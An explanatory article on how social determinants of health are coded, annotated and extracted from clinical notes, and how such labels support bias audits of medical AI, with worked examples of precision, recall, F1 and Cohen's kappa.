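# Extracting social determinants of health from clinical notes to audit medical AI for bias

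## What social determinants of health are and where medical records hold them

Social determinants of health (SDOH) are the conditions in which people live and work that affect their health, such as housing, employment and family support. Doctors, nurses and social workers learn a good deal about these conditions during ordinary care. They record much of it in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient, often as free text in a clinical note, such as "lives alone", "lost his job in March" or "staying in a shelter". Before a computer can count patients by these conditions, a person or a program must turn the text into a structured attribute, a named field with a fixed set of values, such as housing = stable, unstable or unknown.

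Hospitals want these attributes so they can find patients who need help and predict who will fall ill again. A newer use is auditing medical AI. An auditor who knows which patients are homeless or unemployed can check whether a model that predicts patient outcomes works as well for them as for everyone else. The auditor can also check this for a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, when it answers clinical questions.

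### Five domains

The usual American definition comes from Healthy People 2030, the US government's list of health objectives for the decade. Healthy People 2030's *Social Determinants of Health* covers the environments in which people grow up, learn, work, worship and grow old, so far as these affect health, daily functioning or quality of life. Healthy People 2030 sorts them into five domains:

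- economic stability (a lost job, unpaid rent)
- education access and quality (leaving school early, trouble reading)
- health care access and quality (no insurance, no clinic within reach)
- neighborhood and built environment (unsafe housing, polluted air)
- social and community context (living alone, discrimination, a sister who helps with shopping)

The boundaries between categories of social determinants are loose. In *Social and behavioral determinants of health in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review of 79 studies, Bompelli, Wang and colleagues (2021) classified "housing instability" under economic stability but "homelessness" under neighborhood. Many researchers also include habits such as smoking and drinking, and call the broader group social and behavioral determinants. Researchers also study some domains more than others. In *Applications of Natural Language Processing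 and Large Language Models for Social Determinants*, Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of text-reading software. Of these, 72 dealt with housing instability and 65 with employment, but only five dealt with immigration status.

### Facts about a patient and statistics about an area

Researchers use the term SDOH for both facts about an individual, such as a patient's eviction in May, and neighbourhood-level measures, such as a 15% poverty rate in the patient's zip code. Neighbourhood-level measures are much easier to get. *Realizing the potential of social determinants data in EHR systems* (Li, Mowery and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which software converts the patient's address into map coordinates, finds the census tract that contains them, and attaches the tract's figures on income, schooling or crime to the patient's record. In Bompelli and colleagues'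 review, 62% of studies used only individual data, 9% used only neighbourhood data, and 29% used both.

A statistic about an area can be badly wrong for any one person who lives there. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, ranked American zip codes by the poverty rate among older residents. In the poorest quarter of zip codes, the rate was at least 12.3%. An auditor who labels every older resident of a zip code just above that line as poor will mislabel about seven in eight of them.

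### Codes for social problems

Medical records have separate fields for some facts about the patient. Registration staff enter address, race and preferred language, and clinicians may fill in boxes for smoking and alcohol. The main coded field for social problems is the diagnosis list. American hospitals fill it with codes from ICD-10-CM, the national version of the International Classification of Diseases, and send the same codes to insurers with the bill. CDC's *ICD-10-CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the rules in force since October 2026, list ten categories for social circumstances between Z55 and Z65, known as Z codes. Z55 covers education and literacy, Z56 employment, Z59 housing and money, Z60 the social environment, and Z63 family and other close support.

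Coders may report a Z code only as a secondary diagnosis. They may rely on notes by a nurse, social worker or case manager, and on the patient's own statement once a clinician has signed off on it. The record must show a problem, not just a circumstance. Code Z60.2, "Problems related to living alone", applies only if the record shows a risk or an unmet need for help at home, so it doesn't record the same thing as the words "lives alone" in a note. Z codes also can't record that a patient's situation is stable, so a patient without a housing code may have a secure home or may never have been asked.

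### Why the codes are seldom used

Chatterjee and colleagues examined the first hospital stay in 2022 of 7.07 million patients on Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Only 2.1% had a Z code. Akinwunmi, Galusha and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes*, found Z codes for 1.9% of 59,867 young outpatients in a Connecticut health system in 2019 and 2020. In the same period, 12.6% of the state's children lived in households short of food. Rates were higher in the Veterans Affairs system, where *Social Determinants of Health ICD-10 Code Use* found that 28.8% of 13,523 veterans in a drug trial received at least one social code over six years, though the share never passed 10.3% in a single year.

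Doctors often know more about a patient's circumstances than the billing codes show. *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims* (Enich, Tiderington and Cantor, 2025) found the homelessness code on 10.6 of every 1,000 hospital claims in New Jersey's Medicaid program, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers then interviewed 18 physicians, all from hospitals that used the code more than most. The physicians' answers showed that homelessness can be left off a claim for several reasons. The physician may never ask about housing, may ask but not write the answer down, or may write it in the note without assigning a code. Even an assigned code can be dropped when the billing office prepares the claim. One physician knew which patients were homeless but saw no purpose in coding it: "I just don't stick the Z code in there".

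This is partly because insurers had not paid hospitals directly for reporting Z codes, as Chatterjee and colleagues note. The financial incentive has recently become weaker. AHIMA's *Fact Sheet CMS FY 2027 IPPS Proposed Rule* explains that Medicare's payment for a hospital stay depends partly on how severe the patient's illness is. The homelessness codes used to count as a complication or comorbidity, a status that can raise the payment, but AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) reports that Medicare removed that status on October 1, 2026.

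Habit and confusion also limit use of the codes. *Examining Social Determinants of Health During a Pandemic* quotes the American Hospital Association, which attributes this to uncertainty about who may document social needs, the lack of a routine for doing so, and unfamiliarity with the codes. *A National Snapshot of Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Emergency Departments* adds that emergency clinicians may doubt that the codes are relevant to the visit. Akinwunmi and colleagues suggest that some clinicians prefer free text because it can hold context that a code leaves out.

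Z codes are used unevenly as well as rarely, so an auditor who relied on them to identify patients with social problems would start from a skewed sample. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, 19.2% of patients admitted for mental health or disability had a Z code, compared with 1.6% of general medical patients and 0.7% of surgical patients. Within the same hospital, 2.8% of the patients with the fewest serious illnesses had a Z code, compared with 1.5% of the sickest. This makes the coded group look healthier than it should. Within 30 days of discharge, 4.2% of patients with a Z code had died, compared with 5.1% of those without, but after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and other illnesses, patients with a Z code were more likely to die.

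### Questionnaires

A hospital can also ask every patient the same questions and store the answers in fixed fields. Li and colleagues found 29 papers on such screening tools. Most described a questionnaire that the institution had written itself, which makes answers from different hospitals hard to compare. Staff also leave the forms blank. *Assessing the Availability of Data on Social and Behavioral Determinants* (Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2019) studied a Maryland health system where one emergency triage form had a section on shelter, transport and clothing. Staff had completed that section on 5.5% of the 713,702 forms. Some staff are reluctant to ask because they lack the resources to help. In one survey that *Screening Health-Related Social Needs in Hospitals* cites, 51% of providers named this as the biggest barrier to asking, ahead of lack of time.

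### What one health system's notes contained

Hatef and colleagues studied how much social information clinical notes hold that coded fields do not. Their coded data covered 5,401,324 patients between January 2003 and June 2018. It included a valid address or zip code for 95% of them and race for 90%, but smoking status for only 32% and alcohol use for 9%. The researchers counted diagnosis codes for social isolation and for housing and financial problems.

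The notes came from 1,188,202 patients and about nine million encounters between July 2016 and May 2018. For each of the three subjects, a team of experts wrote a list of phrases, drawing on medical coding vocabularies, public surveys and earlier studies. A program then searched the notes for those phrases.

| Subject | Patients with a code (of 5.4 million) | Patients with a phrase in a note (of 1.19 million) |
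|---|---|---|
| Social connection or isolation | 35,171 (0.65%) | 30,893 (2.6%) |
| Housing | 10,433 (0.19%) | 35,646 (3.0%) |
| Income or financial strain | 3,543 (0.07%) | 11,882 (1.0%) |

(The paper also gives a lower count for isolation codes, 31,628.) The percentages are not directly comparable because the two columns cover different patients and years. But the notes identified more than three times as many people with a housing or money problem as the codes did, from fewer than a quarter as many patients and over two years instead of fifteen. Later extractors, the programs that read notes and output structured attributes, also find far more affected patients than the codes do.

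Three percent is still a small share, and the phrase list is a major reason. Hatef and colleagues cite an earlier study that found isolation or poor social support in the notes of 16% of its patients, and they attribute such gaps to differences in populations and phrases.

They also checked the search by reading 100 notes drawn at random from those containing the word "homeless". In 64 the patient was homeless. In 14 the patient was not homeless and the word was used for something else, such as a note might do in mentioning that someone volunteers at a homeless shelter. Another 20 contained the question "Is Patient Homeless?", which the record software inserts when the user types a few characters, and in all 20 the answer was no. The last two notes contained both a correct and an incorrect mention.

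A program that looked only for the word "homeless" would have marked all 100 patients as homeless and been right about 64 of them, or 66 counting the two mixed notes. Making it skip the template question would remove 20 errors. The other 14 are harder to remove because the program would have to work out whom the word describes. Every note in the sample contained "homeless", so the check could not measure how many homeless patients the search had missed because their notes used other words, such as "sleeping in his car".

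### Measuring errors, and auditing by group

Researchers use standard measures for an extractor's wrong hits and missed cases. Suppose human annotators read the notes of 100 patients and find 20 with unstable housing. Their judgments are the reference labels used to score the extractor. The extractor marks 25 patients as unstably housed, and 15 of those are among the annotators' 20.

Precision is the share of marked patients who are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of true cases that the extractor finds, 15 of 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

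F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an extractor with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 0.18 rather than the simple average of 0.50.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without a problem whom the extractor wrongly marks as having it. Eighty patients have stable housing and the extractor marks ten of them as unstable, so the rate is 12.5%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how rare the problem is. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had unstable housing, the same rate would produce about 122 false alarms alongside the 15 correct hits, and precision would fall to 11%.

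The same measures apply to the medical AI under audit, but its output is compared with what happened to the patient or with the correct clinical answer. A subgroup audit compares an AI system's error rates between groups of patients, commonly defined by race, sex and age. A model can have equal error rates across these groups and still perform worse for people without a secure home, because each group includes both patients who have one and patients who do not. Housing and work also affect how easily a person can get to a doctor, and risk models have underestimated the future needs of groups that struggle to get care, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out.

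In a hypothetical audit of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, 150 patients did not return. Of these, 100 had stable housing, and the model wrongly flagged 10 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. It also wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 with unstable housing, a rate of 30%. An auditor without housing data would see only the combined rate of about 17% (25 of 150).

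## How a sentence becomes a set of fields

The hypothetical audit above compared 100 patients in stable housing with 50 in unstable housing. Before counting them, someone had to decide what "unstable" means, including whether it covers a patient who sleeps on a sister's sofa. Researchers write such decisions into a label scheme, which lists the attributes, permitted values and rules that annotators follow when they mark up notes. Depending on the scheme, annotators label phrases, label whole sentences, or give the entire note one value for each attribute.

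### Labelling phrases as events

*Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) introduced the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC). Four medical students labelled 4,480 social history sections for 12 determinants, including drinking, employment, insurance and country of origin. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner released a cleaned-up version for a public competition, described in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (2023). This version has 4,405 sections and covers alcohol, drugs, tobacco, employment and living status. Of these sections, 1,877 come from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified critical care records from a Boston hospital, and 2,528 come from University of Washington hospitals.

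SHAC annotators treat each social fact as an event. They first mark a trigger, a word or phrase such as "lives" or "works" that shows what the passage is about. They then attach details, called arguments, some of which are required:

- An employment event needs a status: employed, unemployed, retired, on disability, student or homemaker.
- A living status event needs a time (current, past or future) and a type (alone, with family, with others or homeless).

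Annotators can also mark how long a situation has lasted, how long ago it occurred, or what job the patient does. For these optional details, they mark the words in the note rather than choosing a value from a list.

If the text doesn't determine the value of a required argument, annotators record no event. They skip "Lives in Tacoma", for example, because it doesn't show whether the patient lives alone. *Prompt-based Extraction of Social Determinants of Health Using Few-shot Learning* (Ramachandran, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 often marked phrases of this kind, which the annotators had deliberately skipped.

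The finished annotation is a small file stored alongside the note. In an example from Ramachandran and colleagues, a note lists a residence "with husband and kids". The file records the character positions where that phrase starts and ends and gives it the value "with family". Anyone who doubts a value can use the positions to find the words it came from.

Sometimes the only evidence for a label is a name. Annotators label a patient who stays at a named homeless shelter as homeless, even if the word "homeless" never appears. When Lybarger and colleagues de-identified the Washington notes, they replaced each shelter's name with another from a regional list, because a blank would have removed the evidence for the label.

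SHAC can't be used to measure how common homelessness is among patients, because an algorithm picked 71% of the training sections. It favoured varied text and cases that were hard for an early model to classify, which raised the number of homeless and unemployed patients in the training set. The development and test sections are random samples.

*Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Pediatric Patient Notes* (2024) applies the event design to children's notes and covers ten determinants. In these notes, the employment event may describe a parent's job, so a program that copies the value into the patient's record without checking whose job it is will record the parent's job as the child's.

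### Labelling sentences

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Annotation dataset of social determinants of health from MIMIC-III Clinical Care Database*, released a sentence-level set on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. They began by asking social workers, resource specialists and cancer doctors which social facts matter in care but are hard to find in coded fields. The answers led to six categories:

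| Category | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Employment | employed, unemployed, underemployed, retired, disability, student |
| Housing issue | financial, undomiciled, other |
| Transportation issue | distance, resources, other |
| Parental status | has a child under 18 |
| Relationship | married, partnered, widowed, divorced, single |
| Social support | present, absent |

A sentence can have several labels or none. The researchers also classified a value as adverse if it might create a need for help. Unemployment and disability are adverse, for example, but retirement isn't.

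The public set contains 5,328 sentences from 200 notes on 183 patients. Unlike SHAC, it covers whole notes, because nurses and social workers often write notes that have no social history section, so most of the text has nothing to do with social circumstances. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4,968 sentences (93%) have no social label. Of the rest, 180 mention a relationship, 122 social support, 70 employment and 27 a young child. Only three mention a housing issue, which is too few to distinguish a good housing extractor from a mediocre one, since missing one sentence would reduce recall to 67%.

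### Labelling whole notes

The largest of these sets, *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH* (Gu, He and Yang, 2026), has labels for whole notes. It covers 7,225 notes from 6,382 patients and was published on PhysioNet in September 2026. It combines two earlier collections and corrects 68 labels, 30 of them on housing. The first collection is the Guevara set, with its sentence labels merged into one row per note. The second is *MIMIC-SBDH* (Ahsan, Ohnuki and colleagues, 2021), which contains 7,025 hospital discharge summaries labelled using their social history sections.

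In the discharge summaries, each attribute has a single value. "Economics" is true if the patient has a job, false if the patient does not, and none if the note doesn't mention work. "Environment" is true for any sign of housing, false for homelessness, and none if there is no relevant passage. Social support has two fields, one for support the patient has and one for support lost through death, separation or divorce, because both can apply to the same patient.

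Gu and colleagues kept each collection's original columns so that existing users could switch easily. As a result, the 7,225 notes don't share one scheme. Housing is a single field with three possible values in the discharge summaries, but in the other 200 notes it is a set of yes-or-no columns for different kinds of housing problem. Anyone who pools the two collections has to write the conversion rules.

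### The same patient in three formats

Take an invented social history:

*She lived with her husband until their divorce last year. She is now homeless and has been staying in a shelter for two months. She worked as a cook but lost her job in March. She has a nine-year-old son. Her sister visits every week and helps with meals.*

An annotator who followed the published rules would produce roughly these labels:

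| Sentence | SHAC events | PhysioNet sentence labels | MIMIC-SBDH note values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with husband until divorce | Living status: past, with family; history "until their divorce last year" | Relationship: divorced | Support lost: true |
| Homeless, in a shelter | Living status: current, homeless; duration "for two months" | Housing issue: undomiciled | Environment: false |
| Lost job as a cook | Employment: unemployed; type "cook"; history "in March" | Employment: unemployed | Economics: false |
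| Nine-year-old son | (no event type) | Parental status: yes | (no field) |
| Sister visits weekly | (no event type) | Social support: present | Support present: true |

The SHAC version preserves the most information about time. It records the patient's old home and the shelter as separate events and keeps the phrase "for two months". But it stores "in March" only as text, so a program would need the note's date to work out the year. A program usually can't do this with the released Washington notes, because the team replaced most dates with a marker. SHAC also has no way to record the son or the sister, and the divorce appears only inside a phrase about time, so a count of divorced patients would miss it.

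The sentence labels cover all five facts but drop the two months, the month of the job loss and the occupation. They also depend on where the clinician ended each sentence. If one sentence had introduced "the Mission" as a homeless shelter and a later one had read "She has been sleeping there since May," the later sentence alone wouldn't show that she is homeless. Guevara and colleagues found that one recurring kind of mistake their models made came from information that was in the note but outside the sentence.

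The note-level version contains four values and no dates. It doesn't tie a value to a particular sentence, although Ahsan and colleagues also marked keywords, nearly all single words. It is convenient, though, because a readmission model makes one prediction per hospital stay, and an auditor can join one row of social values to each prediction.

A researcher can turn detailed labels into note-level ones but can't reverse the process. The conversion needs a rule for conflicts, such as the two living situations of the woman in the example. When Lybarger and colleagues reduced their events to one value per section to help choose new text for labelling, they added the value "multiple" for sections that described several events of the same type.

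No version records how bad the situation is, so a woman with a bed in a shelter and a man who sleeps under a bridge would both be "homeless" in SHAC.

### Choosing values for housing

If the woman left the shelter and moved in with her sister, a SHAC annotator would choose "with family", the same value used for someone who has lived with a spouse for 40 years. In MIMIC-SBDH she would probably count as housed, because Ahsan and colleagues accepted phrases such as "lives with wife" as evidence of housing. They also counted patients in long-term care or rehabilitation as housed, so a homeless man who moved to a rehabilitation unit would no longer count as homeless.

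She would get a different label in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024), which studied the notes of pregnant women. The paper gives each note one of four housing values: stable, currently unstable, unstable in the past, or unknown. The researchers chose "currently unstable" for a woman who had recently become homeless and was staying with family, and for a woman in a motel.

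Public agencies also define homelessness differently. Seattle Housing Authority's *Definition of Homeless*, which it uses to decide who gets priority, includes people in emergency shelters but excludes those living temporarily with family or friends. Lee County's *HMIS Definitions Data Collection Elements* treats living in someone else's home because of economic hardship as a sign of unstable housing, a separate category from literal homelessness. A clinician who writes "homeless" may be using any of these definitions.

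Which of the two definitions is better depends on the audit. An auditor who suspects that a model fails people with no mailing address may want the narrow one, but an auditor studying frequent moves would miss many relevant patients if those staying with relatives were left out. Separate values for "shelter" and "staying with relatives" would let both auditors use the same labels. SHAC makes this harder because it uses one field for both where patients live and whom they live with, so "homeless, living in a car with her husband" fits two of its values. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* describes a scheme that records the two separately.

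The comparison group needs as much care. Ralevski and colleagues labelled 539 notes: 223 as currently unstable, 28 as unstable in the past, 164 as stable and 124 as unknown. If an auditor treated every note without a current or past problem as stable, the comparison group would have 288 notes, and 43% of them would give no basis for that label. In Ahsan and colleagues' data, 4,357 notes indicate housing, 63 homelessness, and 2,605 neither. Every housing value in the PhysioNet sentence labels is a problem, so an auditor can use them to find a group with housing trouble but can't tell stable housing from housing that wasn't mentioned.

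### Choosing values for work

"Not working" covers people in very different situations. Here is another invented audit, of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. None of the 1,000 patients in the audit returned, so every flag is a false positive.

| Employment status | Patients | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Retired | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| On disability | 120 | 30 (25%) |
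| Unemployed | 80 | 24 (30%) |

An auditor who keeps the four employment values separate finds a false positive rate of 30% among unemployed patients, three times the rate among employed patients. Grouping unemployed patients with those on disability, as the adverse employment label does, lowers the rate to 27% (54 of 200). Adding retired patients increases the group to 550 and lowers its rate to 16%, which removes most of the gap with employed patients even though the model's errors are unchanged.

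Ahsan and colleagues used the broadest grouping. Their "false" value for employment includes retirement and covers 1,742 notes, compared with 988 for patients in work. Retired patients are older, so a difference between the two groups might come from age. Similarly, a model may do badly on disabled patients because they are ill, whether or not they work.

Separate values help only if the note supports them. In the example from Ramachandran and colleagues, the annotation for "no longer works" is "unemployed", though a clinician could write the same words about someone who has retired. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026) reproduces a SHAC annotation that labels a woman who "does not work outside of the home" a homemaker. The PhysioNet sentence scheme has no homemaker value, and MIMIC-SBDH would count her as not employed.

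### Choosing values for family

Family situation can mean marriage, children, the people in the household or the help a patient receives. Of these, SHAC covers only the household. The PhysioNet sentence scheme has separate categories for relationship, children and support, so it can describe a married woman whose husband gives her no help. MIMIC-SBDH may label the same woman as having support, because in an example from Ahsan and colleagues the word "married" is enough to mark support as present.

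Guevara and colleagues count being single, divorced or widowed as adverse, along with having a child under 18, because each could create a need for social work or other help. This grouping makes sense for a hospital deciding whom a social worker should call. But an auditor who used all adverse family labels as one group would combine a married mother of a toddler with a childless widower of 80, and would learn little about either from the group's error rate.

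MIMIC-SBDH also lacks a clear value for isolation. A "false" for present support means only that the annotators found no passage about it, so the 2,562 notes with that value cover both isolated patients and patients whose clinician wrote nothing about family or friends.

### Shared vocabularies

Translating each scheme into a common vocabulary would make the labels easier to compare. Z codes are an obvious choice, and some values fit them well, such as "homeless" under Z59 and "unemployed" under Z56. But "retired" and "lives with family" have no natural counterpart because Z codes record problems. When Guevara and colleagues matched Z codes to their own labels, every code that matched was adverse. The codes identified only one of the 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse circumstance.

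The Gravity Project, an American collaboration on social data in health care, works on shared definitions and codes for social needs so that hospitals can exchange the information. These codes can't restore distinctions that annotators never made, so if a scheme has merged retired and unemployed patients, separating them requires going back to the notes.

Converting labels from one research scheme to another can also change what they mean. *Synth-SBDH* (2024) presents a collection of artificial clinical text with social labels and converts MIMIC-SBDH to its own categories. The 63 notes that Ahsan and colleagues had labelled as homeless become cases of "housing insecurity". That term suggests a wider group, including people behind on their rent, but the original annotators never looked for them, so a study of housing insecurity that used the converted labels would cover only homelessness.

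### No agreed scheme and few public datasets

Rajwal and colleagues found no unified framework for social determinants across the 142 studies they reviewed. For clinical terms, researchers can use the Unified Medical Language System, which links the names of medical concepts across vocabularies, but social facts have no equivalent. Many studies also gave little detail about their annotation rules, so a reader can't always tell whether "housing instability" means the same thing in two papers.

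After housing and employment, the subjects that these studies covered most often were:

- financial circumstances (44%)
- substance use (37%)
- social isolation (35%)
- living circumstances (29%)
- education (27%)

Language literacy and involvement with the justice system each appeared in about 8%. Rajwal and colleagues suggest that researchers favour housing and work partly because clinicians write about them more explicitly, which makes them easier to label. An auditor interested in a rarely studied subject such as immigration status would probably have to build a scheme from scratch.

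Of the 142 studies, only 29 (20%) used publicly available data, while 81 (57%) used private datasets and seven used data available under specific agreements. Forty-nine shared their code. Even public data can have access restrictions. PhysioNet gives the Gu and Guevara sets only to approved users who have signed a data use agreement.

The public sets also overlap. *Synth-SBDH* lists five earlier ones, and SHAC, MIMIC-SBDH and the Guevara set all draw on MIMIC-III. A method that does well on all three may do so only because it suits how staff at one Boston hospital wrote about critically ill patients between 2001 and 2012. The notes predate Z codes, which came into use in the United States in 2015, so nobody can check the labels against Z codes from the same hospital stays.

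## How people label the notes and why they disagree

Two people can follow the same label scheme and still label a note differently. For example, if a note described a patient as "staying with his brother for now", one annotator might record stable housing and another a housing problem. Researchers score extractors against these labels, so they need to know how often annotators disagree. If annotators often disagree about housing, an extractor's low score on housing may be due to inconsistent labels as much as to software errors.

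### From draft rules to final labels

Most teams draft guidelines, try them on a small pilot set, and then alternate between labelling notes and revising the guidelines. Guevara and colleagues revised their draft after a pilot and spent a month training one of the annotators. Two data scientists then each labelled the same 300 of the team's 800 cancer notes, in four rounds. After each round they discussed their disagreements with an oncologist, and they asked two resource specialists about the cases that were still unclear. One person alone labelled the other 500 notes and the 200 MIMIC-III notes that the team later released.

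Double annotation, in which two people label the same text, takes twice the work, so teams tend to use it for only part of the text. Four medical students labelled SHAC in 12 rounds, but Lybarger and colleagues used double annotation only in the first two, which covered 300 social history sections. They revised the guidelines after the first round and updated the early labels to match. The clean-up before the 2022 competition made the labels more uniform.

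*Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at a Boston hospital group. Two annotators practised on 79 short passages over three training sessions and measured their agreement at the end of each session. They then labelled 226 new passages separately and discussed the differences, with a clinical psychologist as tiebreaker.

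When annotators disagree, a tiebreaker produces a single label but doesn't make the note any clearer. The PhysioNet files contain only the final labels, so users can't tell which ones the annotators disagreed on.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label. It is misleading for rare facts. If 2% of patients are homeless, two annotators who never use the label "homeless" will agree on every note and find nobody. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

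κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose annotators A and B label 1,000 notes for homelessness:

| | B: homeless | B: not homeless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: homeless | 8 | 12 | 20 |
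| A: not homeless | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 976 notes, so p_o is 0.976. Each labels 2% of the notes "homeless". By chance they would both choose "homeless" for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the notes and both choose "not homeless" for 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so p_e is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39.

The low kappa is fair, since the annotators agreed on only eight of the 32 patients that at least one of them called homeless. But kappa also depends on how common the attribute is. If each annotator had called half the patients homeless, the same raw agreement of 97.6% would have given a kappa of 0.95.

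There is no natural cut-off for a good kappa. *SDoH-GPT* (Consoli, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites 0.41 as acceptable in health research. The two annotators above would meet that threshold if they agreed on one more homeless patient, making nine out of 31.

### Agreement on phrases

To calculate kappa, researchers need the number of items that neither annotator marked, which is 968 in the table. When annotators mark phrases, there is no obvious way to count the unmarked items. A 50-word social history contains 1,275 possible runs of consecutive words, and an annotator might mark six of them. If every unmarked run counted as an agreement, raw agreement would always be close to 100%. Lybarger and colleagues add that two people would almost never produce the same full event by chance, so there is very little chance agreement for kappa to correct.

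They used F1 instead, treating one annotator's labels as the reference and scoring the other's as if an extractor had produced them. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. F1 also ignores everything that neither annotator marked. In the homelessness example, precision and recall are both 8 out of 20, so F1 is 0.40, close to the kappa of 0.39. The two are close because kappa approaches F1 as the number of notes that neither annotator marked grows.

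F1 depends on what counts as a match. In one SHAC disagreement, one annotator marked "construction worker" as the patient's job and the other marked only "construction". This is a complete miss if the phrases must be identical, but full agreement if any overlap is enough. Lybarger and colleagues compared such phrases word by word. With the longer phrase as the reference, precision is 1 and recall is one half, so F1 is 0.67. For values that annotators choose from a list, such as "unemployed", the researchers checked only whether both annotators had chosen the same value for the same event, regardless of the exact words marked.

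### Published agreement figures

| Dataset and what annotators had to agree on | Text labelled twice | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC: whether a sentence has an employment or living status event | 300 sections | kappa | 0.94–0.97 |
| Guevara and colleagues: any social category | 300 notes | kappa | 0.86 |
| Guevara and colleagues: adverse categories only | 300 notes | kappa | 0.76 |
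| Wang and colleagues: seven broad domains | 226 passages | alpha | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues: 23 subcategories | 226 passages | alpha | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues: subcategories plus context | 226 passages | alpha | 0.78 |

(Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators.)

The SHAC figures, which also cover alcohol, drugs and tobacco, show that the students nearly always agreed on whether a sentence was about work or living arrangements. They don't show whether the students agreed that a patient was unemployed or homeless. Lybarger and colleagues measured agreement on those values with F1 and described it as high, but all 300 sections came from MIMIC-III, where homelessness is rare. In the test sections, "homeless" made up 2% of living status labels in MIMIC-III and 26% in the Washington notes. At the MIMIC-III rate, the 300 sections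 would contain only about four mentions of homelessness, too few to measure how well people agree about it.

Guevara and colleagues report two agreement figures, both from the cancer notes. Each figure pools the categories, so they don't show whether the annotators agreed more about jobs than about family. The public MIMIC-III set has no agreement figure because only one person labelled it.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less as the question became more specific. Agreement was lowest when they also had to decide whether the fact was current, whether it concerned the patient, and whether the clinician was stating it, suspecting it or only raising a possibility. The task was also easier than labeling ordinary notes. A keyword search had already found the passages, with ten for nearly every subcategory, so annotators didn't have to find one sentence about housing in a long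 note.

Clearer guidelines improve agreement between annotators, but only to a limited extent. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) describes the labelling of social history sections from Nantes University Hospital. A physician, a language-software researcher and an epidemiologist labelled 100 sections, and their average agreement on marked phrases was an F1 of 0.69. After they revised the guidelines, two of them labelled 200 sections and reached 0.73. After that, each annotator worked alone.

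### Borderline rulings at Nantes

The Nantes guidelines list phrases that could reasonably take more than one label and specify which label annotators must use. The table gives some of these phrases in English translation, with another possible reading of each.

| Phrase | Required label | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| "No home help" | Stable housing | No nurse or carer visits, wherever the patient is staying |
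| "Living with a third party" | Unstable housing | A settled arrangement with a friend |
| "Former warehouseman" | Pensioner | Changed trade, or lost the job at 45 |
| "He was a textile broker" | Other employment situation | Retired |
| "Housekeeper", with nothing else | Currently working | Retired, or out of work |
| "Has just finished his fixed-term contract" | Unemployed | Starts another job on Monday |
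| "Shopping done by daughter" | Has children | (hard to read otherwise) |

Rulings like these make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. If both annotators label every "former warehouseman" a pensioner, their agreement rises even if some of the men are unemployed. An auditor comparing pensioners with unemployed patients would then have some of the unemployed in the wrong group and could not detect the error from any agreement score.

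### Indirect evidence

Annotators differ in how much they are willing to infer from a note. The phrase "no home help" probably counts as stable housing, because a person needs a home before anyone can help in it, but the physician may not have been thinking about housing at all. Without a rule for this phrase, one annotator might choose "stable" and another might leave the field empty.

Consoli and colleagues found similar cases when they compared human labels with those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The model recorded social support for a patient who had daily access to community services. The researchers considered this unjustified, because a person can see a nurse every day and have no friends or family. The model also recorded social support for a patient who "drinks socially". A third patient was looking for housing and had children, but the note didn't make clear whether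 he lived with them.

Labels can also depend on local knowledge. An annotator from outside the Seattle region could easily mistake "Compass housing", a shelter in one of Lybarger and colleagues' examples, for an apartment building.

### Past or present

Clinicians often describe a past situation without saying when it ended. Given a hypothetical note that reads "history of homelessness, has a room until Friday", one annotator could label the patient as housed with past homelessness, another as currently homeless, and a third as unstably housed. SHAC can record both a past and a current situation, but annotators still have to decide which parts of the note describe each.

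Employment raises the same problem. The Nantes annotators have a rule that treats "former warehouseman" and "he was a textile broker" differently, although both describe a job that has ended. Without such a rule, people rely on clues elsewhere in the note. In a case from Consoli and colleagues, the note described a job in the past tense and mentioned that the patient had five great-grandchildren. The human annotators labelled the patient as currently employed, while the model chose "unemployed or retired", which fits the note better.

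### Denials and other negatives

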